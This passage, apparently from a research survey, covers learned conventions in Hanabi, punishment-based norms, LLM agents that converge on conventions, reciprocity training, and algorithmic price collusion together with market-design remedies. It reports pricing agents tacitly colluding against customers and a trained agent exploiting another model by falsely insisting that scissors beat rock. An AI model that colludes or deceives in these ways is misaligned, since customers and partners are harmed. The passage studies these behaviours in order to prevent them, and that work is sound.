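Cross-play may be too easy a test if the agents differ only in the random numbers used in training. Wolski and colleagues also varied details of the software, as independent developers would. In Yokai, another cooperative game, Other-Play agents scored about the same with partners from the same implementation (4.89) as with partners from different ones (4.85). Wolski and colleagues did not test off-belief learning.

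### Measuring reliance on conventions

A drop in cross-play scores shows that agents had incompatible habits but doesn't show where they used them. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, instead examine each card a player chooses to play. From the literal content of the hints and the visible cards, they calculate the exact probability that the play will fail. Over many plays,

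convention gap = average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate

The green card discussed earlier has a predicted failure rate of 7/9, or 78 per cent. If players played many such cards and only 5 per cent failed, the gap would be 73 percentage points.

The table compares off-belief agents in self-play with pairs of human players. It includes a fifth level, which Hu and colleagues released without reporting its results.

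| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Convention gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.6 |
| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.4 |
| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.9 |
| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.9 |
| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.7 |
| Human pairs | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |

Higher-level agents played cards that looked riskier if hints were taken literally, but agents at level 2 and above failed less than half as often as those at level 1. The human games came from hanab.live, where the community publishes and teaches a system of conventions, so the gap would probably be smaller for casual players.

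Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through what those choices literally reveal, and the player uses only information from the game. So if the shuffle is fair and the player has no outside information, a lasting gap is evidence that the partner's choices carried extra information.

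A positive gap doesn't prove that the players shared a convention. A partner that prefers to point out playable cards creates one even if the other player attaches no special meaning to the hints. This may explain the small gap at level 1, where agents choose their hints to be useful. In simulations with such partners, simple rule-based players had gaps of up to 15.5 points.

A gap near zero can also be misleading, because larger gaps in opposite directions can mostly cancel out. When a level 1 agent played with a level 5 partner, the gap on the level 1 agent's plays was only 0.1 points, but it was −19.5 points for cards that no hint had pointed to and +2.5 points for cards that one hint had pointed to. The gap also doesn't measure skill. The human pairs had a larger gap than the level 5 agents but averaged fewer points per game (18.52 versus 24.16).

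A follow-up study, *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026), traced much of the remaining difference to hints about one card that are used to get the partner to play another. When human players responded to such a colour hint by playing a card that no hint had pointed to, the predicted failure rate was 69.6 per cent and the actual rate was 5.7 per cent. Level 5 agents rarely made this kind of play.

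### Blocking conventions after training

Fukushima and Puphal also used action masks to stop level 5 agents from using conventions they had already learned. When neither player could play a card immediately after a hint about its colour, the average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07. Many of the blocked plays took place a turn later. When the agents could never play a card if hints had revealed only its colour, the score fell by 5.77 points, to about 18.3.

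That is below the 20.92 points of level 1 agents, which had learned to play without conventions from the start. The comparison is rough, because the mask forbids some plays that make sense without any convention and doesn't block every convention. But it suggests that a ban lowers scores more if agents can't adapt to it. A level 1 agent gives a second hint when its partner needs one, whereas a level 5 agent has learned to expect a response to the first.

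Blocking conventions one at a time also understates their joint value. When Fukushima and Puphal blocked eight common situations separately, the losses added up to 0.77 points. Blocking all eight together lowered the score by 1.84 points, because the agents could no longer fall back on one convention when they lost another.

### When the trade is worthwhile

Off-belief learning restricts agents only during training, by changing what they assume about earlier actions. Once trained, they may make any legal move, and no program checks or penalises their signals. The conventions it suppresses raise the score all players share, but cause harm under distribution shift, when a new partner doesn't know them. If pricing programs were keeping prices high, the same breakdown between unfamiliar partners could be welcome.

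Whether to accept the restriction depends on how often partners change. If it costs L points with familiar partners and gains G points with unfamiliar ones, it pays when the share of games with unfamiliar partners exceeds

L / (L + G)

In the three-player game, level 1 agents score 3.46 points lower than Other-Play agents in self-play and 3.05 points higher in cross-play, so their average score is higher if more than 53 per cent of games are with strangers from other runs. Level 4 agents score only 0.60 points lower in self-play and 5.66 points higher in cross-play, so their threshold is about 10 per cent. If the strangers resemble Clone Bot instead, the thresholds rise to 79 per cent for level 1 and 26 per cent for level 4. A team that always stays together has no reason to give up its private conventions, but even occasional changes of partner can justify the milder restriction of level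 4.

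## Norms that agents learn by punishing one another

Hanabi players share one score, so none of them gains by harming the others, but agents with separate rewards often do. In a social dilemma, each agent does better in the short term by acting selfishly, but they earn less in total if they all do so than if they all cooperate. In a sequential social dilemma, whether agents cooperate depends on many small actions, such as walking, planting and eating, rather than on a single choice as in the prisoner's dilemma. The agents therefore have to learn how to carry out a strategy as well as which one to choose.

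*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) uses a game of this kind called Allelopathic Harvest. Sixteen agents walk around a field with 384 berry patches, each red, green or blue. The more patches share a colour, the faster each of them regrows, and agents can replant a patch in a different colour. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other half get 2 for green and 1 for any other. The whole group gains if one colour becomes dominant, but the two halves prefer different colours, and an agent that spends its time planting eats less than one that leaves the planting to others.

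The table applies the game's growth rule to a field where every patch has yet to regrow. It assumes both halves of the group eat equal shares of each colour.

| Field | Berries per step | Average value of a berry | Points per step for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 0.12 | 1.33 | 0.16 |
| All blue | 0.37 | 1 | 0.37 |
| All red or all green | 0.37 | 1.5 | 0.55 |

Nobody prefers blue, yet an all-blue field brings the group more than twice as much as a mixed one.

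To tell every agent to plant red, a designer must control all the agents and know how the berries grow. Learned norms are most attractive when the designer can do neither. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of cars from competing companies. The companies may want to keep their cars' reward functions secret, and human drivers don't have published reward functions, but anyone can honk at a car that cuts in. If cars recorded the honking, other cars could learn the local driving customs from it.

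### Learning to enforce a taboo

Punishment can remove the gain from selfish behaviour, but learning agents don't start out knowing how to punish. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studied how they learn to do so in a simpler game without a social dilemma. Berries were plentiful, and an agent that ate the wrong one harmed only itself.

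Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of 12, foraged for 1,000 time steps. Each berry was worth 4 points. Pink berries were poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps, when it reduced the value of each later berry to 1 point. By then an agent had eaten many other berries, so it could hardly learn which one had poisoned it. Agents could also fire a beam at each other. The agent that fired lost 20 points, and the agent it hit lost 35.

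Köster and colleagues compared populations under three conditions. Some had no rules. In others, pink berries were taboo. An agent that ate one appeared to the others in a different colour, and whoever hit it with the beam received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. The remaining populations had the same taboo and a second, pointless one on a harmless berry. Each agent had its own neural network, trained by reinforcement learning on its own points alone.

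Without rules, agents never learned to avoid the poison. Agents with either set of taboos did learn to, because punishment followed the mistake much sooner than the poison's effects did. They first stopped punishing agents that had done nothing wrong, then became better at punishing those that had, and only after that began to avoid the taboo berries.

The pointless taboo sped this up. It produced more violations early on, so agents got more practice at punishing, a skill they could use to enforce both taboos. Groups with two taboos earned significantly more than groups with one in the fourth, fifth and sixth tenths of training, although the result for the sixth tenth is not significant after correcting for testing ten periods. Late in training, the two-taboo groups also ate fewer taboo berries in total, despite having twice as many kinds to avoid.

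To check the explanation, Köster and colleagues put single agents in a room with only one object. Agents trained with two taboos were quicker to punish a marked agent and more likely to avoid a pink berry. Among the 15 populations with one taboo, those whose agents punished more readily early in training also avoided the poison better later (correlation −0.86). Among the 15 with two taboos, the correlation was weaker (−0.46) and not statistically significant.

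Each justified punishment lowers the group's total by 20 points, since the target loses 35 and the punisher gains 15. A poisoned agent loses 3 points per berry, so one punishment loses the group about as much as poison does over seven berries. Once the agents had learned, groups with taboos earned more than groups without, even after subtracting the points lost to punishment. But training took about a billion time steps, and the second taboo helped only in the middle of it. A designer could presumably lift that taboo once the agents had learned to punish, but Köster and colleagues kept the rules fixed throughout.

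The designers also chose the taboos and rewarded the agents for enforcing them, so the agents learned only to enforce and obey a norm they were given. Since the designers knew which berry was poisonous, they could have used an action mask to block it, which would have prevented all poisoning from the first step without punishment or training in compliance. The experiment shows that decentralised enforcement can work and has a net benefit compared with having no rule, but it doesn't show an advantage over making the violation impossible.

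### Learning what the group punishes

Vinitsky and colleagues let the content of the norm emerge too. Their agents could also hit each other with a beam. The first hit froze an agent for 25 steps, and another within 50 steps cost it 10 points and removed it from the game for a while. The agents learned as follows:

1. Whenever one agent had another in range, a public record stored what it saw and whether it fired. All agents could read the record.
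2. Each agent trained a classifier on these records, a small neural network that estimates how likely the group is to punish what the agent is looking at.
3. An agent that fired received a small bonus if its classifier put this probability at one half or more, and a penalty twice as large if it didn't.
4. Each agent then used ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise its berries plus these bonuses, minus the penalties.

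The procedure does not favour any colour. If agents happen to punish green planters slightly more often at the start, the classifiers learn this pattern, the bonuses encourage agents to punish green planters even more, and planting green stops being rewarding.

The comparison group used the same learning algorithm without the bonuses. Over 20 training runs of the harvest game, groups with classifiers planted more than half the field in one colour on average, and they earned more than the comparison groups, even after subtracting what they lost by being punished. They did not fire the beam more often. Agents in both groups already used it to drive rivals away from berries, and the norm changed whom they aimed at. In a second game, agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up so that apples would grow. Groups with classifiers again earned more over ten runs, but this time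 they also punished more.

Results varied widely between runs because chance events early on differed. Some groups settled on blue and punished agents for planting anything else. By the arithmetic above, an all-blue field yields 0.21 points per step more than a mixed field, but 0.18 fewer than an all-red or all-green one. Since a group stuck on blue is better off than one without a norm, its members have little reason to abandon it, although every one of them would do at least as well with red or green.

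The agents also needed more help from the designers than "emergent" suggests. They changed colour according to what they had last planted, and turned grey after eating, so a classifier could recognise a free-rider from a single image. They also got the full benefit only when the record of punishments was public. In the pollution game, agents that learned only from punishments they had seen themselves did better than the comparison group but worse than agents that could see the whole record.

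### When members or conditions change

The main argument for learned norms is that they can change when circumstances do. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents could change theirs only to a limited extent, because their classifiers stopped learning after 50 or 100 million steps, depending on the game. When Vinitsky and colleagues let the classifiers keep learning in the pollution game, earnings rose quickly and then collapsed. One possible reason is that once punishment has eliminated a behaviour, the classifier gets no more examples of it and stops labelling it as disapproved. If a disease later slowed the growth of red berries, agents whose classifiers had stopped learning would still receive bonuses for punishing those who planted green.

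Vinitsky and colleagues built both games in Melting Pot, a set of environments for testing agents with both familiar and unfamiliar partners. They report results only for agents playing with the group they trained in, so their experiments don't show whether a newcomer would learn the norm or be punished indefinitely.

Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020), in *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, designed agents for groups whose members come and go. Each agent learns from its own encounters whether going ahead or waiting pays better in a given situation, and it passes this experience on to newcomers with the same goals. In traffic, such a norm may give one road the right of way. If that road becomes busy, cars on the other may wait forever, as they would under a fixed rule. Mashayekhi and colleagues therefore give agent i, which has the right of way, a "guilt" term towards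 the waiting agent j:

guilt = −β × max(fⱼ − fᵢ − c, 0)

Here fᵢ and fⱼ are the costs that agents i and j have borne so far, c is the inequality that an agent tolerates, and β is its sensitivity. If j's costs are 20, i's are 5, c is 10 and β is 0.5, the guilt is −2.5. If going ahead was originally worth 6 points more to i than waiting, and the gap in costs stays the same, i gives way after three such encounters. In simulations of a junction, the method improved both fairness and the group's total gains. It assumes that agents know each other's costs and report their experience truthfully, which is a demanding assumption for cars from rival companies.

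Agents can also learn norms without punishment. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), newcomers quickly infer the rules from how experienced agents behave, and the norms persist as the population changes. This removes the need to spend resources on enforcement, but only because the agents are built with a preference for complying, whereas a selfish agent could learn the same rules and ignore them.

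### How few agents can overturn a convention

A few stubborn members may change a group's norm even when conditions stay the same. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested this with language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), using a game much like Shoham and Tennenholtz's imagined factory robots choosing between connectors. In each round, two agents drawn at random from a group each named a letter. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents saw only their own last few rounds, and their instructions did not mention a larger group.

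In each group of 24 agents choosing among ten letters, all the agents agreed on one letter, usually within about 15 rounds per agent. Groups of up to 200 took about as long. Failed matches were enough punishment to produce agreement, without any agent deliberately punishing another.

Groups of Llama 3.1 agents choosing between Q and M settled on M in all 40 runs, although individual agents had no initial preference. The bias came from how agents reacted to failure. An agent that had played M and then Q, and had failed to match its partner both times, chose M next in 85 per cent of cases. After failing with Q and then M, agents chose Q in only 45 per cent. Testing each agent separately before its first round would not have revealed this bias.

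Flint Ashery and colleagues then started with groups that fully agreed on one letter and added agents that always named the other. The table shows how many of these committed agents it took to convert the rest.

| Model | Group size | To overturn M, the favoured letter | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
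| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without outside pressure. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent. All four models are now old, and their thresholds differ so much that they are a poor guide to those of current models. The differences do show that the stability of a learned convention depends on both the model and the convention, so no single figure can describe it.

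Learned norms have a real disadvantage in that a faulty or hostile minority could change them, whereas it couldn't persuade robots to ignore an action mask. But a designer can use the same weakness to repair a norm. If a group has settled on a poor norm, the equivalent of blue berries, a few committed agents may be enough to move it to a better one without reprogramming the rest.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that these conventions emerged at all. Research on coordination games is probably in the models' training data, so the agents may have reproduced its findings. When Barrie and Törnberg showed the game to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as the best move.

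Flint Ashery and colleagues (2025) responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that every model they tested, when asked, assumed it was playing against a single opponent. Agents following the textbook advice for that case would have stuck to their first success, so different pairs would have locked in different letters and the group would never have agreed. Agents following a known script also wouldn't have given up an established convention, whether under pressure from a minority or, as the Llama 3.1 groups did, spontaneously. This argument is convincing about the group's behaviour, though the models' knowledge of such games may still have helped them. It doesn't show how well they would coordinate in a situation that nobody has written about.

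### Reciprocity between language models

Matching letters involves no conflict of interest. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained language models in games where the agents' interests conflict. In one, Trust-and-Split, two agents repeatedly divide ten coins. Each is secretly dealt rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values each at 1. Each sends one message, then both state at the same time how many coins they want. If they request more than ten in total, they receive coins in proportion to their requests. Afterwards both see the hands and requests, so they can tell who lied.

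If the coins always go to the agent that values them more, the pair earns 100 points per round, or an average of 50 each. If both ask for everything, they get five coins each and earn 50 and 5 points, an average of 27.5.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, models from several families all became greedy. They honestly told each other their hands and then asked for all the coins. Piche and colleagues compared this with two other methods. One rewards each agent for the pair's total score. The other, Advantage Alignment, teaches reciprocity. Ordinary training reinforces an action according to its advantage A, which measures how much better the result was than expected. Advantage Alignment replaces A with

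A + βγ × P × B

where B is the partner's advantage from the same action, P is the sum of the agent's own earlier advantages, with recent ones counting most, β sets the strength of the effect, and γ is a discount factor. If the agent has done well lately, P is positive and training favours actions that help the partner. If it has done badly, P is negative and training favours actions that hurt the partner.

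The table shows average points per round for a small model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters.

| Training | With its own kind | With greedy agents | Greedy partner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Shared reward | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The shared reward is clearly the better choice for someone who owns both agents, but agents that use it are easy for partners from elsewhere to exploit. Reciprocal agents score 8.3 points lower than shared-reward agents when each is paired with its own kind, and 8.7 points higher when the partner is greedy. By the formula used for Hanabi, reciprocity is the better choice only if at least 49 per cent of partners are greedy.

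But that calculation treats the partners' behaviour as fixed, and partners may be learning too. When Piche and colleagues trained a new agent against a reciprocal one, it learned to cooperate, because greed didn't benefit it. When they trained an agent against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025 set to a low reasoning effort, the agent learned to exploit the model, sometimes by insisting that scissors beat rock, which a stronger model would probably reject.

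Trust-and-Split also shows how a fixed partition can reduce earnings. A rule that gave each agent five coins would prevent all cheating, but it would earn the same 27.5 points as mutual greed. The reciprocal agents earned 14.1 points more because they could use information that only they had. An outside rule could match their score only if whoever applied it knew the agents' hands.

But the training was unreliable. In two of eight runs, agents became greedy despite Advantage Alignment. All three runs with another model, Olmo 3, broke down after about 400 training steps and produced malformed text, although Piche and colleagues had not adjusted the settings for that model. The method also needs access to both agents' rewards during training, though not afterward, and competing companies may refuse to share them.

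### Norms that harm outsiders

When two agents share ten coins well, nobody else loses. If the agents were sellers instead, cooperating would mean keeping prices high, and defecting would mean undercutting the other. Advantage Alignment would then teach each seller to keep its price up as long as the other did, and to retaliate against a price cut. Its formula doesn't include the customers' losses. Darius and colleagues list this kind of tacit collusion, in an energy market, among the harmful patterns that interacting AI agents may produce.

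Vinitsky and colleagues' classifiers would be no safer, because they learn whatever the group punishes. The researchers acknowledge that in some games their method might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms. Agents can also influence a partner's learning for their own benefit. Piche and colleagues cite ShapeLLM, a 2025 method with which language-model agents steered opponents into exploitable outcomes.

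Better enforcement wouldn't help the customers either, because a seller can gain less from cutting its price when other sellers punish the cut faster and more reliably.

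## Pricing programs that keep or change their rivals

If sellers keep prices high by punishing price cuts, someone outside the market may be able to disrupt this by changing which sellers compete with each other. An online marketplace that assigns sellers their rivals could do this without limiting what each seller's agent may do, including what price it sets.

### Two sellers and two benchmarks

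Economists often model price competition as a Bertrand duopoly, in which two sellers set prices at the same time and buyers then choose. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used a version in which each unit costs 1 to make. The products differ slightly, so the cheaper seller attracts more buyers but not all of them, and some people buy nothing. Seller 1 sells

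q₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and its profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁. The table applies the formula to three pairs of prices.

| Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

The first row is the Nash equilibrium, where neither seller can gain by changing its price alone. It serves as the competitive benchmark. The second row is the monopoly benchmark, the price that a single owner of both firms would choose. Two separate sellers have trouble staying there, because either can raise its profit from 0.34 to 0.41 by cutting its price to 1.66. Researchers place results between the two benchmarks on a scale:

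profit level = (profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

A level of 0 is competitive, and a level of 1 is as profitable as a monopoly.

### Learners that found high prices on their own

Calvano and colleagues' sellers used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run value of each action a in each situation s. Here the action is a price, and the situation is the pair of prices from the previous round. After each round, the program updates the entry it has just used:

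new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + δ × best Q(s′, a′))

The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, s′ is the new situation, and δ is the weight given to the future. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries a random one, less often as time passes. Because of the last term, a price that pays well now can get a low estimate if poor rounds tend to follow it.

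Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, pairs of these programs reached profit levels between 0.7 and 0.9. Nobody had told them to cooperate, and they could not communicate. When Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices. This made the cut unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. Programs that gave the future little weight (δ = 0.35) reached a profit level of only 0.16.

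Learning typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds. *Artificial Collusion*, a critique in the journal *Management Science*, finds that Q-learners reach collusive equilibria too slowly to matter to a firm. It also objects that the simulations commit competitors to the same algorithm. Calvano and colleagues presented their result as a proof of concept, and it is better evidence that such collusion is possible than that it is common.

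### A randomised test of fixed partners

In those simulations, the same two sellers always met. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, tested whether that affects prices. They used Calvano and colleagues' market with 33 possible prices, and each run had four agents trading in 16 parallel markets for 8,000 rounds. In half the runs, agents A and B always met in eight of the markets, and C and D always met in the other eight. In the other half, the computer drew new pairs at random after each episode, which lasted 50 rounds on average.

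Arslan and colleagues also varied whether agents saw their rival's last prices and whether they could send short messages, which turned out to carry no useful information. They ran each of the eight combinations five times. Every agent combined a small language model with a Q-learning table, and the table in effect set the price.

In September 2026, before the first of these 40 runs, Arslan and colleagues registered their hypotheses, statistical tests and code. In their main registered test, keeping the same partner raised the profit level, averaged over training, by 0.27 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35). The profit level was higher with the same partner in all 20 pairs of matching runs. For comparison, sellers that choose prices at random reach a level of 0.38.

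Arslan and colleagues ran a second registered test of whether fixed partners also learned to punish price cuts more. They forced one agent to price four steps below its rival and watched the rival for 25 rounds. A seller that picks its most profitable price each round also lowers its price when undercut, so they subtracted that reaction from the rival's. This ordinary competition generally accounted for a third to a half of what looked like punishment. After the correction, the result was inconclusive, and the test had only about an even chance of detecting the smallest effect the researchers cared about.

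The remaining results are exploratory, except for a registered test with unfamiliar opponents, discussed below. For the exploratory results, Arslan and colleagues either chose the analysis after seeing data or ran the experiment outside the registered plan. The table shows profit levels by what agents could see. The last column comes from longer runs of the Q-learning tables alone, without messages.

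| Rival's prices | Partners | Average over 8,000 rounds | After a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | fixed | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Visible | changing | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| Hidden | fixed | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Hidden | changing | 0.23 | 0.06 |

When agents could see their rival's prices, changing partners mostly delayed the rise. By the end of the 8,000 rounds, the gap was 0.15, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.46. When prices were hidden, the gap was 0.52 at the same point, and it was still there after a million rounds. In the long run, agents stayed close to the competitive level only when prices were hidden and partners changed. This pattern is based on five runs per condition.

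### Why prices rose without punishment

Agents can't punish a price cut they can't see, but they still charged high prices when prices were hidden, averaging 1.66 if they kept the same rival and 1.58 if their rivals changed. Most of these prices were not equilibria. A cut of four steps would have raised profit at once from 80 per cent of the starting points that Arslan and colleagues tested for agents with the same rival, and the rival would not have responded. The agents had failed to learn that undercutting was profitable. An investigator who looked only for punishment would miss these high prices. Checking for profitable price cuts would reveal most of them.

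Arslan and colleagues favour an explanation called "spontaneous coupling", an idea from 2022. Two agents that keep meeting learn from the same sequence of prices. When one tries a high price and earns well, the other also earns well in that round, whatever it was doing, so the estimates in both tables drift upwards together. Neither agent has to react to the other or expect retaliation. If rivals keep changing, an agent's next rival has learned from different rounds, and the estimates no longer rise together.

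Some of the evidence supports this. Plain Q-learners without a language model showed the effect in all 25 further sets of runs, with an average rise of 0.31. The effect disappeared (−0.03) when there were only two agents, because rematching always returned the same partner. It was also absent (−0.04) in learners that update their estimates for all prices at once, which in theory should not couple.

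The tables of fixed partners also grew more alike, but with hidden prices, about half of that similarity also appeared between plain Q-learners that had never met. An agent that meets several rivals may instead adapt to their average behaviour, which is more competitive than a single regular partner's, and this explanation fits many of the same tests. Arslan and colleagues conclude that their evidence is consistent with coupling but doesn't establish it.

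The number of partners seems to matter more than how long a pairing lasts. Compared with full rematching, one permanent partner raised the profit level of plain Q-learners by 0.23 (interval 0.13 to 0.33), while about three permanent partners raised it by 0.05 (−0.07 to 0.17). The three-partner case came from a programming error, but Arslan and colleagues kept it because it was informative. Its interval is too wide to show that three regular partners limit profits as well as constant rematching does. In a related test, drawing new partners after only a quarter of episodes lowered profits about as much as drawing them after every episode. A marketplace might therefore need to intervene only occasionally.

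### Mixed results for language models

Arslan and colleagues also let untrained language models set the prices. Four copies of a model played 500 rounds, each reading a record of its own last 30 rounds. The table shows profit levels over the last 100 rounds when the prompt left out the rival's price, though an agent could in principle have worked it out from its own sales.

| Model | Same partner | New partner each round |
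|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, repeated | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Rematching made a large difference to the Qwen models and none to the other two, which priced high whether or not their rivals changed. When the prompt included the rival's price, keeping the same partner raised the smaller Qwen model's level by 0.22 in the first ten pairs of runs but by only 0.01 in ten more. Part of the effect of rematching came from mixing rounds with different partners in the agents' records. When rematched agents saw only their earlier rounds with the current partner, their level rose from 0.04 to 0.25. All these models are small and old, so the results are weak evidence of how current ones would respond.

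### What rematching costs

How much rematching reduces performance depends on whose performance is counted. The table shows the sellers' joint profit and the buyers' surplus (the value buyers get beyond what they pay) late in training, in runs without messages. Because of rounding, a total may differ by 0.01 from the sum of the two figures beside it.

| Rival's prices | Partners | Sellers' profit | Buyers' surplus | Total |
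|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | fixed | 0.62 | 0.49 | 1.11 |
| Visible | changing | 0.58 | 0.52 | 1.10 |
| Hidden | fixed | 0.58 | 0.54 | 1.12 |
| Hidden | changing | 0.49 | 0.63 | 1.12 |
| Nash equilibrium | | 0.45 | 0.72 | 1.16 |

Rematching reduced sellers' profit by about 6 per cent when prices were visible and 16 per cent when they were hidden. Buyers gained roughly what sellers lost, so their combined gains barely changed. Buyers would have gained more if rematched sellers had settled on unequal prices less often. With hidden prices, rematched sellers ended up 7.8 price steps apart, compared with 2.5 for sellers with fixed rivals.

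Agents with a fixed partner might also become too dependent on it, like Hanabi agents that score poorly with partners they didn't train with. In a registered test, Arslan and colleagues gave trained fixed-partner agents new partners from the same run that they had never traded with. Their profit level fell by 0.18 on average (interval 0.08 to 0.28). Almost all of the drop occurred when prices were visible.

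This doesn't show that rematched agents cope better with strangers, because they had already met every other agent in their run. Arslan and colleagues later paired plain Q-learners with strangers from other runs. With visible prices, agents trained with a fixed partner lost 0.28 and rematched agents lost 0.18. The difference of 0.10 has an interval from −0.07 to 0.26, so most of the loss may come from meeting someone new. In this market, too, buyers usually gain when a seller loses.

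Arslan and colleagues did not model other costs of rematching, such as the expense of running it. Rematching is also possible only where a marketplace assigns the sellers, which rules out cases like two petrol stations on the same road.

### Taking turns

A marketplace could instead let sellers change their prices only in a fixed order. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, simulated such a market with two Q-learners. When they had only a few prices to choose from, they often reached collusive equilibria. With more prices, they increasingly fell into cycles in which they undercut each other step by step until one raised its price sharply. Average prices stayed above the competitive level.

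Making sellers take turns setting prices, a rule meant to restrain them, can even support collusion, because it guarantees each seller a chance to retaliate against a price cut. In Klein's model, production costs nothing, the cheaper seller gets all the buyers, and a price of p brings 1 − p sales in total. Two sellers that both charge the monopoly price of 1/2 earn 0.125 each per period. Suppose prices come in steps of one sixth and one seller cuts its price to 1/3. It earns 0.22 in that period, but then the rival can go down to 1/6, and the first seller sells nothing until its next turn. It has then earned 0.22 over the two periods, compared with the 0.25 it could have earned by keeping its price at 1/2.

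Calvano and colleagues also say that committing to a price for two periods may make coordination easier. Klein's results for programs that take turns setting prices broadly agree with Calvano and colleagues' results for simultaneous pricing. This suggests that taking turns need not prevent collusion, but it doesn't show that taking turns raises prices.

### Learning rules that cannot sustain high prices

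Two other approaches leave the pairing and the timing unchanged. One restricts how the programs learn. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, define a class of learners that almost never choose an action if a single other action would have done better in nearly every past round. They prove that two sellers that learn this way end up charging competitive prices almost all the time.

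The proof works by elimination. In Calvano and colleagues' market, where the highest price is 1.97, the demand formula gives the following steps:

1. Whatever the rival charges, a price above about 1.68 earns less than 1.68 does. Both sellers therefore learn to avoid prices above 1.68.
2. Once rivals rarely charge more than 1.68, any price above about 1.56 has nearly always earned less than 1.56. The sellers drop those prices too.
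3. The ceiling continues to fall, to 1.51, then 1.49, and towards the Nash price of 1.47. The same reasoning rules out prices that are too low.

If neighbouring prices on the sellers' list are at most ε apart, only prices within 2ε of the Nash price survive.

Several standard methods qualify, including multiplicative weights, which gradually shifts probability towards prices that have done well. They still qualify if they keep separate records for different situations, defined for example by the rival's last price, so memory alone doesn't lead to collusion. Q-learning doesn't qualify because it takes the future into account, so it can learn to avoid a price cut that raises profit now but starts a price war.

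It would not be enough to require only that each seller do about as well over time as it would have done with the best single price. Nisan and Zerah also prove that sellers who meet this weaker requirement can still charge arbitrarily high prices in a version of the market where buyers always buy from someone.

Getting this guarantee clearly means giving up some capability. Nisan and Zerah acknowledge that their learners can't accept a loss today for a larger gain later, so such a seller presumably couldn't learn to charge a low introductory price to win regular customers. The theorem also assumes that both sellers use these rules, and sellers that profit from high prices have little reason to adopt them voluntarily.

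### Differences between sellers

The other approach relies on differences between sellers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models compete in Calvano and colleagues' market for up to 1,000 rounds. The prompt told each seller how much weight to give future profits, which was 0.95 for patient sellers and zero for short-sighted ones. The table shows how far average prices were above the competitive price of 1.47. The main model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, had ten runs per row, and GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model, had five.

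| Sellers | DeepSeek | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% | 57% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% | 36% |
| Only one sees the rival's past prices | 7% | 42% |
| Two short-sighted sellers | 0% | −29% |
| Larger and smaller model | 21% | not tested |
| Language model and Q-learner | 2% or 8% | not tested |

In the last row, the lower figure is for a Q-learner that had stopped learning, and the higher figure is for one that continued. Unequal access to data reduced prices because the seller without the data did not respond to attempts to raise prices together. In one run, that seller kept its price at 1.60 and its better-informed rival settled at 1.55. A difference in model size had almost no effect on the final price. The larger model held a steady price, and the smaller one learned to follow it.

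Differences helped less with GPT-5-mini, which still priced 36 to 42 per cent above the competitive level. A marketplace therefore can't rely on differences to prevent high prices.

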